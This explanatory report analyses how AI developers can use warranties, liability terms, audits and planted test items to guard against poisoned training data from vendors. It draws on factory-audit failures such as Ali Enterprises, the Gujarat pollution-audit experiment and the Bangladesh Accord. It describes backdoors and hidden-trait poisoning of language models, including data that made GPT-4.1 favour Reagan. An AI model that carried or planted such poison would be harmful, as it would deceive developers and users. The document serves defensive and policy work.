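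A **duty to notify** is inexpensive and could matter a great deal, because the vendor is likely to learn of a break-in or a rogue employee before the buyer does, and a prompt warning could let the buyer stop a training run. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, recommends that vendors report compromised components and problems with data integrity. The duty should also cover suspected problems and problems with data already delivered. A vendor has a reason to keep quiet if a warning could lead to a claim, so a buyer might agree to a lower liability cap for problems that the vendor reports promptly.

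Finally, the vendor has to **pass these obligations on to its subcontractors**. Foley recommends this too, because a vendor can't supply records that its own suppliers never gave it. At present, a vendor's warranties can exclude data from other companies. Appen, for example, doesn't warrant data that a customer asks it to obtain from another company. Even when the obligations are passed on, the developer usually has a contract only with the vendor. If a subcontractor supplied the poisoned data, the vendor would have to pursue the subcontractor, which might have a lower liability cap.

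### How much deterrence a capped warranty provides

Suppose that a vendor does warrant its data, with a cap of $10 million. Poisoned data would cost the developer $500 million, but there is only a 5% chance that the developer would both discover the poison and prove who was responsible. What the vendor can expect to pay if it delivers poisoned data is

expected liability = chance of discovery and proof × the smallest of the loss, the cap and the vendor's assets.

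Here that is 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million. The vendor faces a thousandth of the loss it could cause.

Liability terms affect how much care a vendor takes. Suppose a second reviewer for every answer would cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a poisoned delivery from 1% to 0.5%. The reviewer would save the developer $2.5 million in expected losses (0.5% of $500 million). The vendor would save only 0.5% of its expected liability, and the table shows that saving under different terms.

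| Terms and circumstances | Expected liability for poisoned data | Vendor's saving from a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million cap, 5% chance of proof | $0.5 million | $2,500 |
| $10 million cap, certain proof | $10 million | $50,000 |
| No cap, 5% chance, vendor has $20 million | $1 million | $5,000 |
| No cap, 5% chance, vendor can pay in full | $25 million | $125,000 |

The last row is the only one in which the vendor saves more than the reviewer costs. With a $10 million liability cap, even certain proof would not make the reviewer worth paying for. Removing the cap would not do so either if the vendor had only $20 million.

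The third row illustrates what the economist Steven Shavell, in a 1986 paper, called the judgment-proof problem. Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to be careful, because a court can't take more than they have. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, which would partly cover losses they could never have paid. A small data vendor that supplies a very large developer is in this position, and so is a subsidiary whose parent company has left it with few assets.

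A buyer can ask the vendor's parent company for a guarantee, require the vendor to carry insurance, or hold back part of the price for a year or two. An insurer might inspect the vendor before covering it, which would help with password security and background checks, but the insurer would be no better than anyone else at finding poisoned data.

Liability does even less to deter a vendor that plants poison on purpose. If Larkfield paid $1 million for the picnic answers, the vendor would net $0.5 million on these figures. It would also risk damage to its reputation and possibly prosecution. Courts in many countries won't let a company that committed fraud rely on a liability cap, but the buyer would first have to prove the fraud.

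### Proving which dataset was responsible

The 5% in the example is invented, but the real figure is probably low because the developer has to find the backdoor, trace it to one delivery, and show that the data was already poisoned when it arrived. The developer can prove the last point if it kept the original file and a hash that both sides had agreed on, but tracing the backdoor to a delivery is harder.

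Suppose three vendors supplied similar data and one of them delivered poisoned data, but the evidence points equally to each. The chance that any particular vendor was responsible is one in three. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the developer could lose against all three.

Retraining the model without each delivery in turn might show which vendor supplied the poisoned data. With ten vendors, this would take ten more training runs, which is feasible for fine-tuning but hardly for pretraining. Even then, the test could implicate an innocent vendor whose clean data had helped the poison take effect.

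Foley warns that causation "becomes conjecture" without records of where a system's components came from and how they changed. The firm adds that a vendor's own statements may not be enough in major litigation, because nobody independent has verified them. The Coalition for Secure AI says it is hard to assign blame or legal liability after a failure because so many companies are involved in collecting data, training models and building applications.

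### The case for asking anyway

A warranty can be worthwhile even if it rarely deters anyone, because a developer that can prove a breach can recover some money without showing that the vendor was negligent. A $10 million payment would not cover a $500 million loss, but it might pay for the investigation and a new round of fine-tuning.

Warranties can also help buyers tell careful vendors from careless ones. Suppose a careful vendor's deliveries have a 0.1% chance of being poisoned and a careless vendor's have a 2% chance. If poisoning causes a $500 million loss, the buyer has a 5% chance of proving it, and the vendor has enough money to pay, an uncapped warranty would cost the careful vendor an average of $25,000 per contract and the careless one $500,000. The careful vendor can therefore offer the warranty much more cheaply. With a $10 million cap, the averages fall to $500 and $10,000,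 and either vendor could readily sign. This reasoning assumes that vendors know their own risk, which is doubtful because nobody has reliable figures for how often poisoning happens.

The strongest argument for these contract terms is that a vendor has a reason to keep accurate records if it expects someone to read them. For example, a sample clause in Law Insider's *Data Usage for AI Sample Clauses* requires the seller to keep records of its data sources and show them to the buyer on request.

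A buyer can ask for warranties about procedures instead of content. The vendor might promise that two named people reviewed every answer, that no chatbot drafted the answers, and that it used only subcontractors on an agreed list. An auditor can catch a breach of these promises even if nobody finds poisoned data.

The payments can then be much smaller. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example owes a fixed $300,000 if an audit finds that it skipped the second review, and audits catch half of such cases. Skipping the review would cost the vendor $150,000 on average, while doing it costs $100,000. This penalty gives the vendor a better reason to hire the second reviewer than the $10 million warranty did, but it can't ensure that the reviewer will notice a problem in the data.

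### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific about poisoning than these contracts. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or decisions about access to essential services, and three of its articles are directly relevant to purchased data.

Article 10 requires the company that provides such a system to manage its training data properly, which includes documenting where the data came from and how it was labeled and cleaned. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualifier similar to the one security agencies allow curators. Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate. Article 25 requires the provider and the companies that supply components, tools or services for the system to specify in a written agreement the information,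 technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Article 25 gives a buyer a legal reason to insist on records and cooperation, but it doesn't require the supplier to warrant that its data hasn't been poisoned. It also doesn't mention datasets by name, though paid labeling looks like a service under any ordinary reading.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but its developer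 must document the training data under separate rules for general-purpose models.

Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, deals more directly with unchecked promises. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. They must seek contractual assurances from direct business partners and take appropriate measures to verify that the partners comply. A company that relied on contract clauses can still be liable under national law.

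In early 2026, the EU narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to non-EU companies with that turnover inside the EU. Its duties begin in July 2029. The amendment also dropped a common EU rule on when victims can sue. A developer of that size might have to check how a data vendor treats its workers, but not whether the data contains a backdoor. The directive lets companies use independent third parties, including auditors, for the verification.

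## Ali Enterprises: a factory certified weeks before a fatal fire

Clothing brands have relied on outside auditors since the 1990s, when journalists and campaigners exposed child labor and poverty wages in their suppliers' factories. These auditors carry out social audits, which check working conditions against a written standard. One of the best-documented failures was at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. The factory received one of the industry's most respected certificates three weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there on 11 September 2012.

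### How the factory got its certificate

The certificate was for SA8000, a standard that Social Accountability International (SAI), a nonprofit organization in New York, created in 1997. It sets requirements in areas including health and safety, wages, working hours and child labor. A former factory manager told Type Investigations that the certificate nearly guaranteed orders (*The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People*, 2020).

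SAI leaves factory inspections to commercial firms licensed by an affiliate. One of these firms, the Italian company RINA, handed its work in Pakistan to a local firm called RI&CA. Industry officials told The New York Times that RINA never sent its own staff to Karachi and supervised RI&CA by telephone or at meetings in the Middle East (*Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*, 2012).

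RI&CA's inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates between 2007 and 2012, about five times the rate of Bureau Veritas, a larger competitor in Pakistan. A team of English monitors told SAI that this worried them. SAI's affiliate supervised RI&CA more closely but did nothing further.

The way audits were funded also favored a pass. Pakistan's government paid factories up to 400,000 rupees ($4,100) toward an SA8000 audit, but they received the full amount only if they got the certificate. In 2011, SAI advised the three licensed firms in Pakistan to stop accepting this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner continued.

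RI&CA inspected Ali Enterprises between 25 June and 5 July 2012. RINA's technical committee approved the audit on 3 August, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August.

### The hazards the auditors missed

The fire broke out at about six in the evening among rolls of denim in a storage area. It spread quickly through the main building, where about 660 people were working. Managers had put grilles on the upper windows to prevent theft, so workers couldn't jump out, and many suffocated. Others died in the basement. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* reports a dispute over whether saboteurs started the fire, but either way, many people died because they couldn't get out.

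*Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019) lists what the auditors failed to report: locked fire escapes, blocked windows, a broken fire alarm, piles of garments in front of exits, and a wooden mezzanine on which many of the victims died. Anyone entering that part of the factory would have seen the mezzanine. The auditors also reported one production unit instead of three, and two exits on every floor, although two floors had only one emergency exit.

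Kelly and colleagues therefore question whether the auditors ever entered the building. SAI says that two auditors made two visits and spent a total of ten audit days there. Careless work during those visits would explain the errors about as well as the auditors never having gone inside.

Kelly and colleagues wrote for the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group that has campaigned against RINA, but SAI's own investigation reached similar conclusions. Type Investigations reports that SAI found the auditors had missed or ignored many obvious dangers and accepted fire training records that were evidently fake. SAI also found that the factory employed hundreds more people than RINA had claimed, which matters because SA8000 rules allow shorter audits for smaller workforces. A former RINA auditor in India, Kishore Sharfudeen, had already complained to SAI that RINA undercounted workers there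 to save time, but SAI cleared RINA of wrongdoing in October 2011.

The auditors could not rely on what workers told them, either. According to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, survivors said managers had warned them of an inspection and coached them to lie about their working conditions, under threat of dismissal. A stitching supervisor told The New York Times that managers had the plant cleaned and put up first-aid boxes before inspectors came, then put the boxes away afterward. He had never taken part in a fire drill in his 18 months at the factory.

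Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, did find serious problems when he visited in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering the factory. Each time, he found a locked fire exit. On the last visit, managers showed him forms that employees had supposedly signed to confirm their safety training. When he asked the employees, they said they had never received the training or signed the forms. That visit was within weeks of RI&CA's audit, so a competent auditor could evidently have found the hazards despite the managers' preparations.

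### RINA's explanation

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with SA8000 when it was audited and no longer did so two months later. It points to photographs taken after the fire, which it says show conditions substantially different from when the audit took place. It also says it can't release the audit report for legal reasons.

Some conditions could have changed in two months. Managers can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again the same evening, and stock can pile up in front of an exit within days. But later changes don't explain why the report described one unit instead of three or recorded fire training that had never taken place. Shaikh also found his locked exit in July, around the time of the audit.

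The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal group in Berlin, obtained a copy of the report and showed it to survivors. Workers said in affidavits that the report's photographs were at least six years old. If the workers are right, the photographs can't show what the factory looked like in the summer of 2012.

### Lawsuits and an unsigned agreement

The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says an independent auditor checked the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems were left. KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith. Shaikh found a locked fire exit in both 2011 and 2012.

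Four representatives of survivors and bereaved families sued KiK in Dortmund, Germany, in March 2015, according to ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*. The court accepted jurisdiction in 2016 but dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit for claims had passed. It did not decide whether a buyer that relies on a faulty audit can be liable to the people harmed. KiK contributed to compensation for the families, as the Clean Clothes Campaign acknowledged in an open letter to RINA.

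Survivors and labor groups filed a complaint against RINA under the guidelines for multinational companies set by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but each member country has an office that can mediate disputes about them. The Italian office accepted the complaint in April 2019. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* describes the resulting compromise, under which RINA would pay $400,000, or about $1,600 for each person killed, and send a representative to express sympathy to the families. RINA would also improve its own risk checks and disclose its policies on corruption and conflicts of interest.

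The complainants signed in March 2020, but RINA refused. According to the campaign, one of the complainants, RINA indicated that the payment was the main obstacle. The OECD records that the Italian office still recommended a "humanitarian gesture" that would not imply liability. In June 2021, RINA (2021) said it was committed to acting on the recommendations.

SAI stopped RINA from issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan but allowed it to continue elsewhere. SAI also required unannounced safety visits in Pakistan and banned subcontracted audits in high-risk countries.

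When the factory's owners faced murder charges, their lawyer argued that the certificate proved they had run a model business. A data vendor accused of negligence could likewise cite a clean audit in its defense, even if the audit was poor.

### What large studies of factory audits found

Ali Enterprises wasn't the only factory where a disaster followed a favorable audit. In 2012, the German auditing firm TÜV Rheinland praised the "good construction quality" of a factory in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,134 people. Campaigners publicize the worst cases, so these cases can't show how often audits fail. Researchers have examined auditing firms' records to learn what usually affects an audit.

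Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single large auditing company had carried them out between 2004 and 2009, and its auditors reported 6.5 violations on average. To keep differences between good and bad factories from distorting the results, the researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another. Their model was

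expected violations = exp(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where a is the factory's own level, each x is a feature of the audit or its circumstances, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. When the supplier or its agent paid, for example, b was −0.08, which multiplies the expected number of violations by exp(−0.08), or 0.92.

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
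| Team includes an auditor who has inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained auditor has taken one more course | 2% more |
| Unannounced visit | No significant change |

If the supplier pays for an audit and a returning auditor carries it out, the two effects multiply, so the audit would report 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.88 times as many violations, or 5.7 instead of 6.5.

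These effects are too small to explain how auditors could overlook a missing exit. But Short and colleagues could count only what auditors wrote down, so their comparison wouldn't reveal a hazard that every auditor leaves out. Brands chose nearly all of the factories for audit. Only 751 of the audits followed an outside organization's protocol, under which a factory might pick its own auditor. The results are therefore weak evidence about factories that look for a lenient certifier.

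Sarosh Kuruvilla and colleagues at Cornell University examined whether auditors receive true information. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that about 45% of 40,458 audits relied on unreliable or falsified information. In China and India, more than half of the 31,652 audits did, so the share elsewhere must have been below a third. Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* puts the overall figure at 41%. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws, as one would expect if factories falsify records to pass.

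A good audit score may therefore be weak evidence of conditions in a factory. In *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the suppliers of a clothing company and a home products retailer. In Chinese factories, neither higher audit scores nor longer relationships with the buyer were associated with fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security, according to a summary by Harvard Business School.

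Audits can improve conditions when failing one has consequences. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, followed more than 1,000 suppliers of the clothing company Gap. When Gap used audits only to help factories improve, a factory's grade had almost no effect on its later compliance. After Gap's purchasing department began threatening to drop suppliers that failed, a failing grade raised later compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Data from a separate inspection program supported these results. An AI developer that audits its vendors but never rejects one can probably expect little from the audits.

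### The same failures at a data vendor

Five weaknesses in factory auditing contributed to the failure at Ali Enterprises or to RINA's defense of it: the client pays the auditor, managers know when the auditor is coming, managers coach the staff, the certifier subcontracts the audit, and buyers treat one inspection as lasting proof. All five could arise at a data vendor, though some would be easier to deal with there.

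A vendor that wants a certificate to show its customers will often choose and pay the auditor, as a factory does. If the auditor is too strict, the vendor can hire another one next year. Middlemen can make this worse. Type Investigations found that most of RINA's social audit clients in India came through a few consultants whom factories hired to get them certified. RINA paid these consultants up to 10% of the auditing revenue for each client they sent. A large AI developer can avoid the problem by choosing and paying the auditor itself, but smaller customers may have to rely on whatever certificate the vendor already has.

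Advance warning should matter less at a data vendor, because much of the work leaves records. A vendor could assign a second reviewer to every answer during the week of the audit and stop afterwards, but the auditor could ask for the review logs from a randomly chosen week six months earlier. This works only if the vendor can't falsify its logs the way some factories falsify wage records. Surprise visits alone may add little, since they made no significant difference in the audits that Short and colleagues analyzed.

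A vendor could coach its writers just as easily. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports that workers at most of the sites in its recent investigations described how employers or recruiters hid possible violations. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of Kuruvilla's book, notes that factories in China can hire coaches to help them pass audits. Freelance writers who depend on a vendor for their next assignment would have a similar reason to say they never use a chatbot.

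Auditors can get more honest answers by speaking to workers privately. At Hansae Vietnam, a complex of clothing factories that brands had audited 26 times in 2015, the Worker Rights Consortium interviewed workers off-site and learned of forced overtime and the firing of pregnant women. The 26 audit reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of these problems the auditors found. In Pakistan, brands still rely too much on audits that don't involve workers meaningfully, according to *Silenced* (2026), a report by the Pakistani labor research institute PILER.

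Private interviews would be less useful for finding poison, however. Workers at Ali Enterprises could see the bars on the windows, but the colleagues of a writer who planted sixty lemonade answers may know nothing about them. The colleagues could still tell an auditor whether anyone really reviews the answers.

Subcontracting could weaken the audit of a data vendor. The certifier may pass the inspection to a local firm that it barely supervises, as RINA did. The vendor may also have subcontracted the writing, so an auditor who visits only its head office won't meet the people who produce the data. A buyer can require the auditor to name everyone who does the inspection and to cover the vendor's subcontractors. The buyer could also send its own staff to inspect the vendor. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that a global clothing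 brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outsourced ones.

An audit goes out of date at least as quickly at a data vendor as at a factory. A new project may bring in new writers, and one person with a password could add sixty answers the day the auditor leaves. But a data buyer has an advantage over a clothing brand, because it can keep the delivered file and use a hash to confirm it hasn't changed. An auditor can examine how the vendor made that dataset, and the findings will remain true of it, though they won't apply to the next delivery.

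### Hazards that an auditor can see

Better auditing would probably have exposed the dangers at Ali Enterprises. Shaikh noticed a locked exit without special equipment, and the bars on the windows were in plain view. A buyer that received an honest report could have insisted on repairs or moved its orders to another factory.

An equally careful auditor could confirm that a data vendor follows its procedures and still miss hidden-trait poison, which no reader would recognize. The auditor could watch a conscientious reviewer read and approve a poisoned example, and neither would notice anything wrong.

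## Gujarat and Bangladesh: two audit reforms with measured results

The auditors at Ali Enterprises, the clothing factory that passed an audit weeks before a fatal fire, had little to gain from reporting a locked exit. Two reforms elsewhere changed what auditors gain from reporting honestly and what happens after they report a problem, and both have published results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomized experiment on pollution audits. In Bangladesh, clothing brands signed a binding safety contract with trade unions after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013.

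### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor, though the state regulator certified the audit teams. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

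The low price of audits was a sign that the rules weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

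- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

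Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings at the same plants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
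| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, then, nearly three readings in ten were false passes. The new rules removed about 80% of them.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report a plant's emissions as just under the limit, where the regulator was unlikely to investigate further. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the re-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

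In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the new rules didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports this as a 28% cut. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often stayed over the limit, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

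Those plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings slightly over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. As at Gap's suppliers, audits changed behavior mainly where a penalty was likely.

The estimate of the pollution cut is less certain than that of false reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. Roughly three in ten plants under each set of rules filed no audit.

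The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect. But the changes probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take the higher pay and still file false reports, and even with re-checks, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient. A buyer who copied only one of the four changes couldn't count on the same result. The test also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who make the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

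Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the plant a say in who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee. The guidelines also require double-checks of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But another clause provides for audits that a project's own developer assigns, so companies may still be able to choose their auditors. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique in Law and Other Things, finds gaps in transparency and in who has authority over the audits.

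### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh took effect a month after the collapse. It began with 43 brands, according to *Thirteen years on* by IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that signed the Accord. By 2018 it had about 200 brands and covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm.

A social audit usually ends with a confidential report to a client. Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected each building, and the program published their findings and a repair plan for every factory. Engineers then returned to check the repairs. Anyone can still look up the findings and plans on the International Accord's *Bangladesh factories* page.

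The contract also gave the brands duties that the unions could enforce through arbitration. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* describes the two disputed duties. Brands had to make their suppliers complete repairs by fixed deadlines and agree on commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.

In 2016, IndustriALL and its partner UNI brought cases against two brands, and both brands settled. According to IndustriALL, one agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for supporting workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The settlements showed that the contract could cost a brand money. But the tribunal never ruled on whether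 either brand had broken the contract, and the brands' names remain secret, so neither brand's reputation suffered much.

By 30 June 2026, inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories and confirmed repairs for 81% of them. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) separately lists hazards that factories report as fixed but inspectors have not checked. Including these raises the repair rate to 88%. The difference is small overall but large for some hazards.

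| Hazard | Number found | Repair confirmed | Repair confirmed or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Structural strengthening | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

Regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025, so the boiler figures don't mean that factories lied. The confirmed share had already risen from 7% in the RMG Sustainability Council's previous quarterly report, but most of the progress that factories claim on boilers will remain unconfirmed until inspectors return.

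Engineers found 39% of all hazards on a follow-up visit. Presumably some had arisen since the first visit, and the first engineer had overlooked others. A certificate based on one visit would not have accounted for either kind.

These figures are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because they have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of the repairs factories would have made anyway after a disaster that drew worldwide attention. Still, the repair record is large and detailed enough that the program probably made a substantial difference.

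Critics can point to slow progress. About 18,000 hazards found in first inspections still await confirmed repairs, although some factories joined late. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers were especially slow to start. The Express Tribune's *Ten killed, dozens hurt, in Bangladesh garment factory blast* (2017) reported that an explosion killed ten people that year at a factory that supplied European customers. The boiler inspections began eight years later.

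Another weakness is that the brands that signed buy from only about a third of Bangladesh's clothing factories, according to Global Deal's *Achieving effective human rights due diligence in the garment and textile industry*. Uncovered factories can keep selling to brands that never signed. A fire in October 2025 killed 16 people at a site outside the program, IndustriALL reported.

The inspectors' independence is also in question. Since June 2020, the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners run jointly with brands and unions, has carried out the inspections in Bangladesh. Owners therefore share control of the organization that inspects them, which is the kind of conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed. Some people also doubted before the handover that the council was ready, according to Just Style's *Fire breaks out in Bangladesh cotton spinning mill*.

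The brands' commitments now fall under the International Accord, whose 300 signatory brands buy from over 2,000 factories that employ 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The current contract took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023).

### Choosing and re-checking a data vendor's auditor

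A large AI developer can hire its own auditor, and smaller customers could copy the Gujarat reform by setting up a pooled fund. Every vendor that wanted to sell to them would pay a fixed fee, and the fund would draw an auditor at random from an approved list.

An auditor's fee has to cover the work. Reading 2,500 cooking answers at three minutes each takes 125 hours, which costs $7,500 at $60 an hour, so an auditor who offers to do it for $2,000 probably won't read them all.

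Random assignment requires a pool of competent auditors, but only two or three may be qualified to audit a set of advanced chemistry problems. An auditor also needs time to learn a vendor's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients.

Re-checks would work well for a vendor's procedures, because questions about them have definite answers. If an auditor reports that two people reviewed every answer in a certain week, a second auditor can check the report against the same logs and contact the same reviewers. If each result has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who invents m results goes undetected with probability 0.8^m, which is about 11% for ten invented results.

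### Shared findings and paid repairs

The Accord let many brands rely on one inspection, so a factory couldn't show each customer a different audit. AI developers could keep a shared register of audit findings on data vendors. A vendor that skipped its reviews would then risk losing every customer that used the register. Vendors would have to agree to this in their contracts, since terms like Defined.ai's forbid a customer from showing data to outsiders without permission. Developers would also have to keep the poison that auditors had caught out of anything they published, because attackers could learn from it what to avoid. They could name vendors with missing review logs without that risk.

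Paying for repairs may be the most useful idea to borrow. In the earlier warranty example, a second reviewer was worth far more to the developer than to the vendor, so the developer could pay the $100,000 cost itself and have an auditor confirm that the reviewer was doing the job.

Enforcement is harder to copy. In Bangladesh, unions took the buyers to arbitration on behalf of workers whose lives were at risk. The data trade has no obvious equivalent to the unions, with both a reason to bring a claim against a careless developer and a contract that allows it. Developers could give that right to whoever runs their pooled fund, but they would be authorizing claims against themselves.

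### Testing an auditor with planted items

Besides procedures, a buyer wants to know whether the auditor would recognize a poisoned answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical paper in which the economist David Rahman proposed testing a monitor by secretly changing something at random and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Duflo's team didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varied on its own and the colleges could measure it. A data buyer has no such measurement, so it would have to plant the changes.

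Suppose the developer draws a random sample of 2,500 of its 50,000 answers for an auditor to read. Before handing the sample over, it mixes in 40 harmless answers of its own. Each recommends a different invented product in response to a different cue, so finding one doesn't help the auditor find the rest. The planted answers have to read like the vendor's, and the developer keeps a list of them so it can delete them before training.

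The auditor flags 28 of the 40. The estimated recognition rate is

r = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%.

Forty items are few enough for luck to matter. A standard approximation for the 95% range is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n) = 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.70 ± 0.14,

so the true rate plausibly lies between 56% and 84%. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many planted items, or 160.

This result supplies a value for r, which was only an assumption in the earlier sampling formula. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 60 lemonade answers among 50,000, an auditor has to read about 3 ÷ (0.0012 × r) answers. That is about 3,600 if r is 70%, and between 3,000 and 4,500 across the range for r. The developer's sample of 2,500 was therefore too small for this auditor.

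The approximation fails when the auditor catches none or all of the items. If the auditor had caught none of the 40, the true rate would probably be below 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

An auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything, so the developer also has to count false alarms. If the auditor flagged 250 of the vendor's 2,500 answers along with the 28 planted ones, somebody would have to investigate those 250, which were probably harmless. A developer that followed Gujarat's example and paid auditors for accuracy would have to reward catches and penalize false alarms.

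### Poison that nobody thought to plant

Both reforms had a reliable way to check whether an auditor was right. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe for the same pollutant. In Bangladesh, an engineer could survey a building and calculate whether its columns would hold. Two careful auditors who both pass a dataset, however, may share a blind spot, and no third test reveals what was really in the data. The developer therefore can't determine how many passes were false the way the Gujarat researchers could.

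Planted items provide a known answer only for the kinds of poison the developer planted. The 70% figure measures how well this auditor spots product recommendations, so it can't show whether the auditor would catch hidden-trait poison, such as the data that made GPT-4.1 favor Reagan.

The developer could also plant items that carry a harmless hidden trait. Suppose that 20 of its 40 items recommend products and 20 carry a hidden trait, and the auditor flags 14 of the first group and none of the second. The overall rate of 35% would be wrong for both kinds, so the developer should score them separately. Each score would then be based on only 20 items, and the range for product recommendations would widen to between 50% and 90%. A score of zero on hidden traits would still be useful, because the developer would then know not to treat a clean audit as evidence against them.

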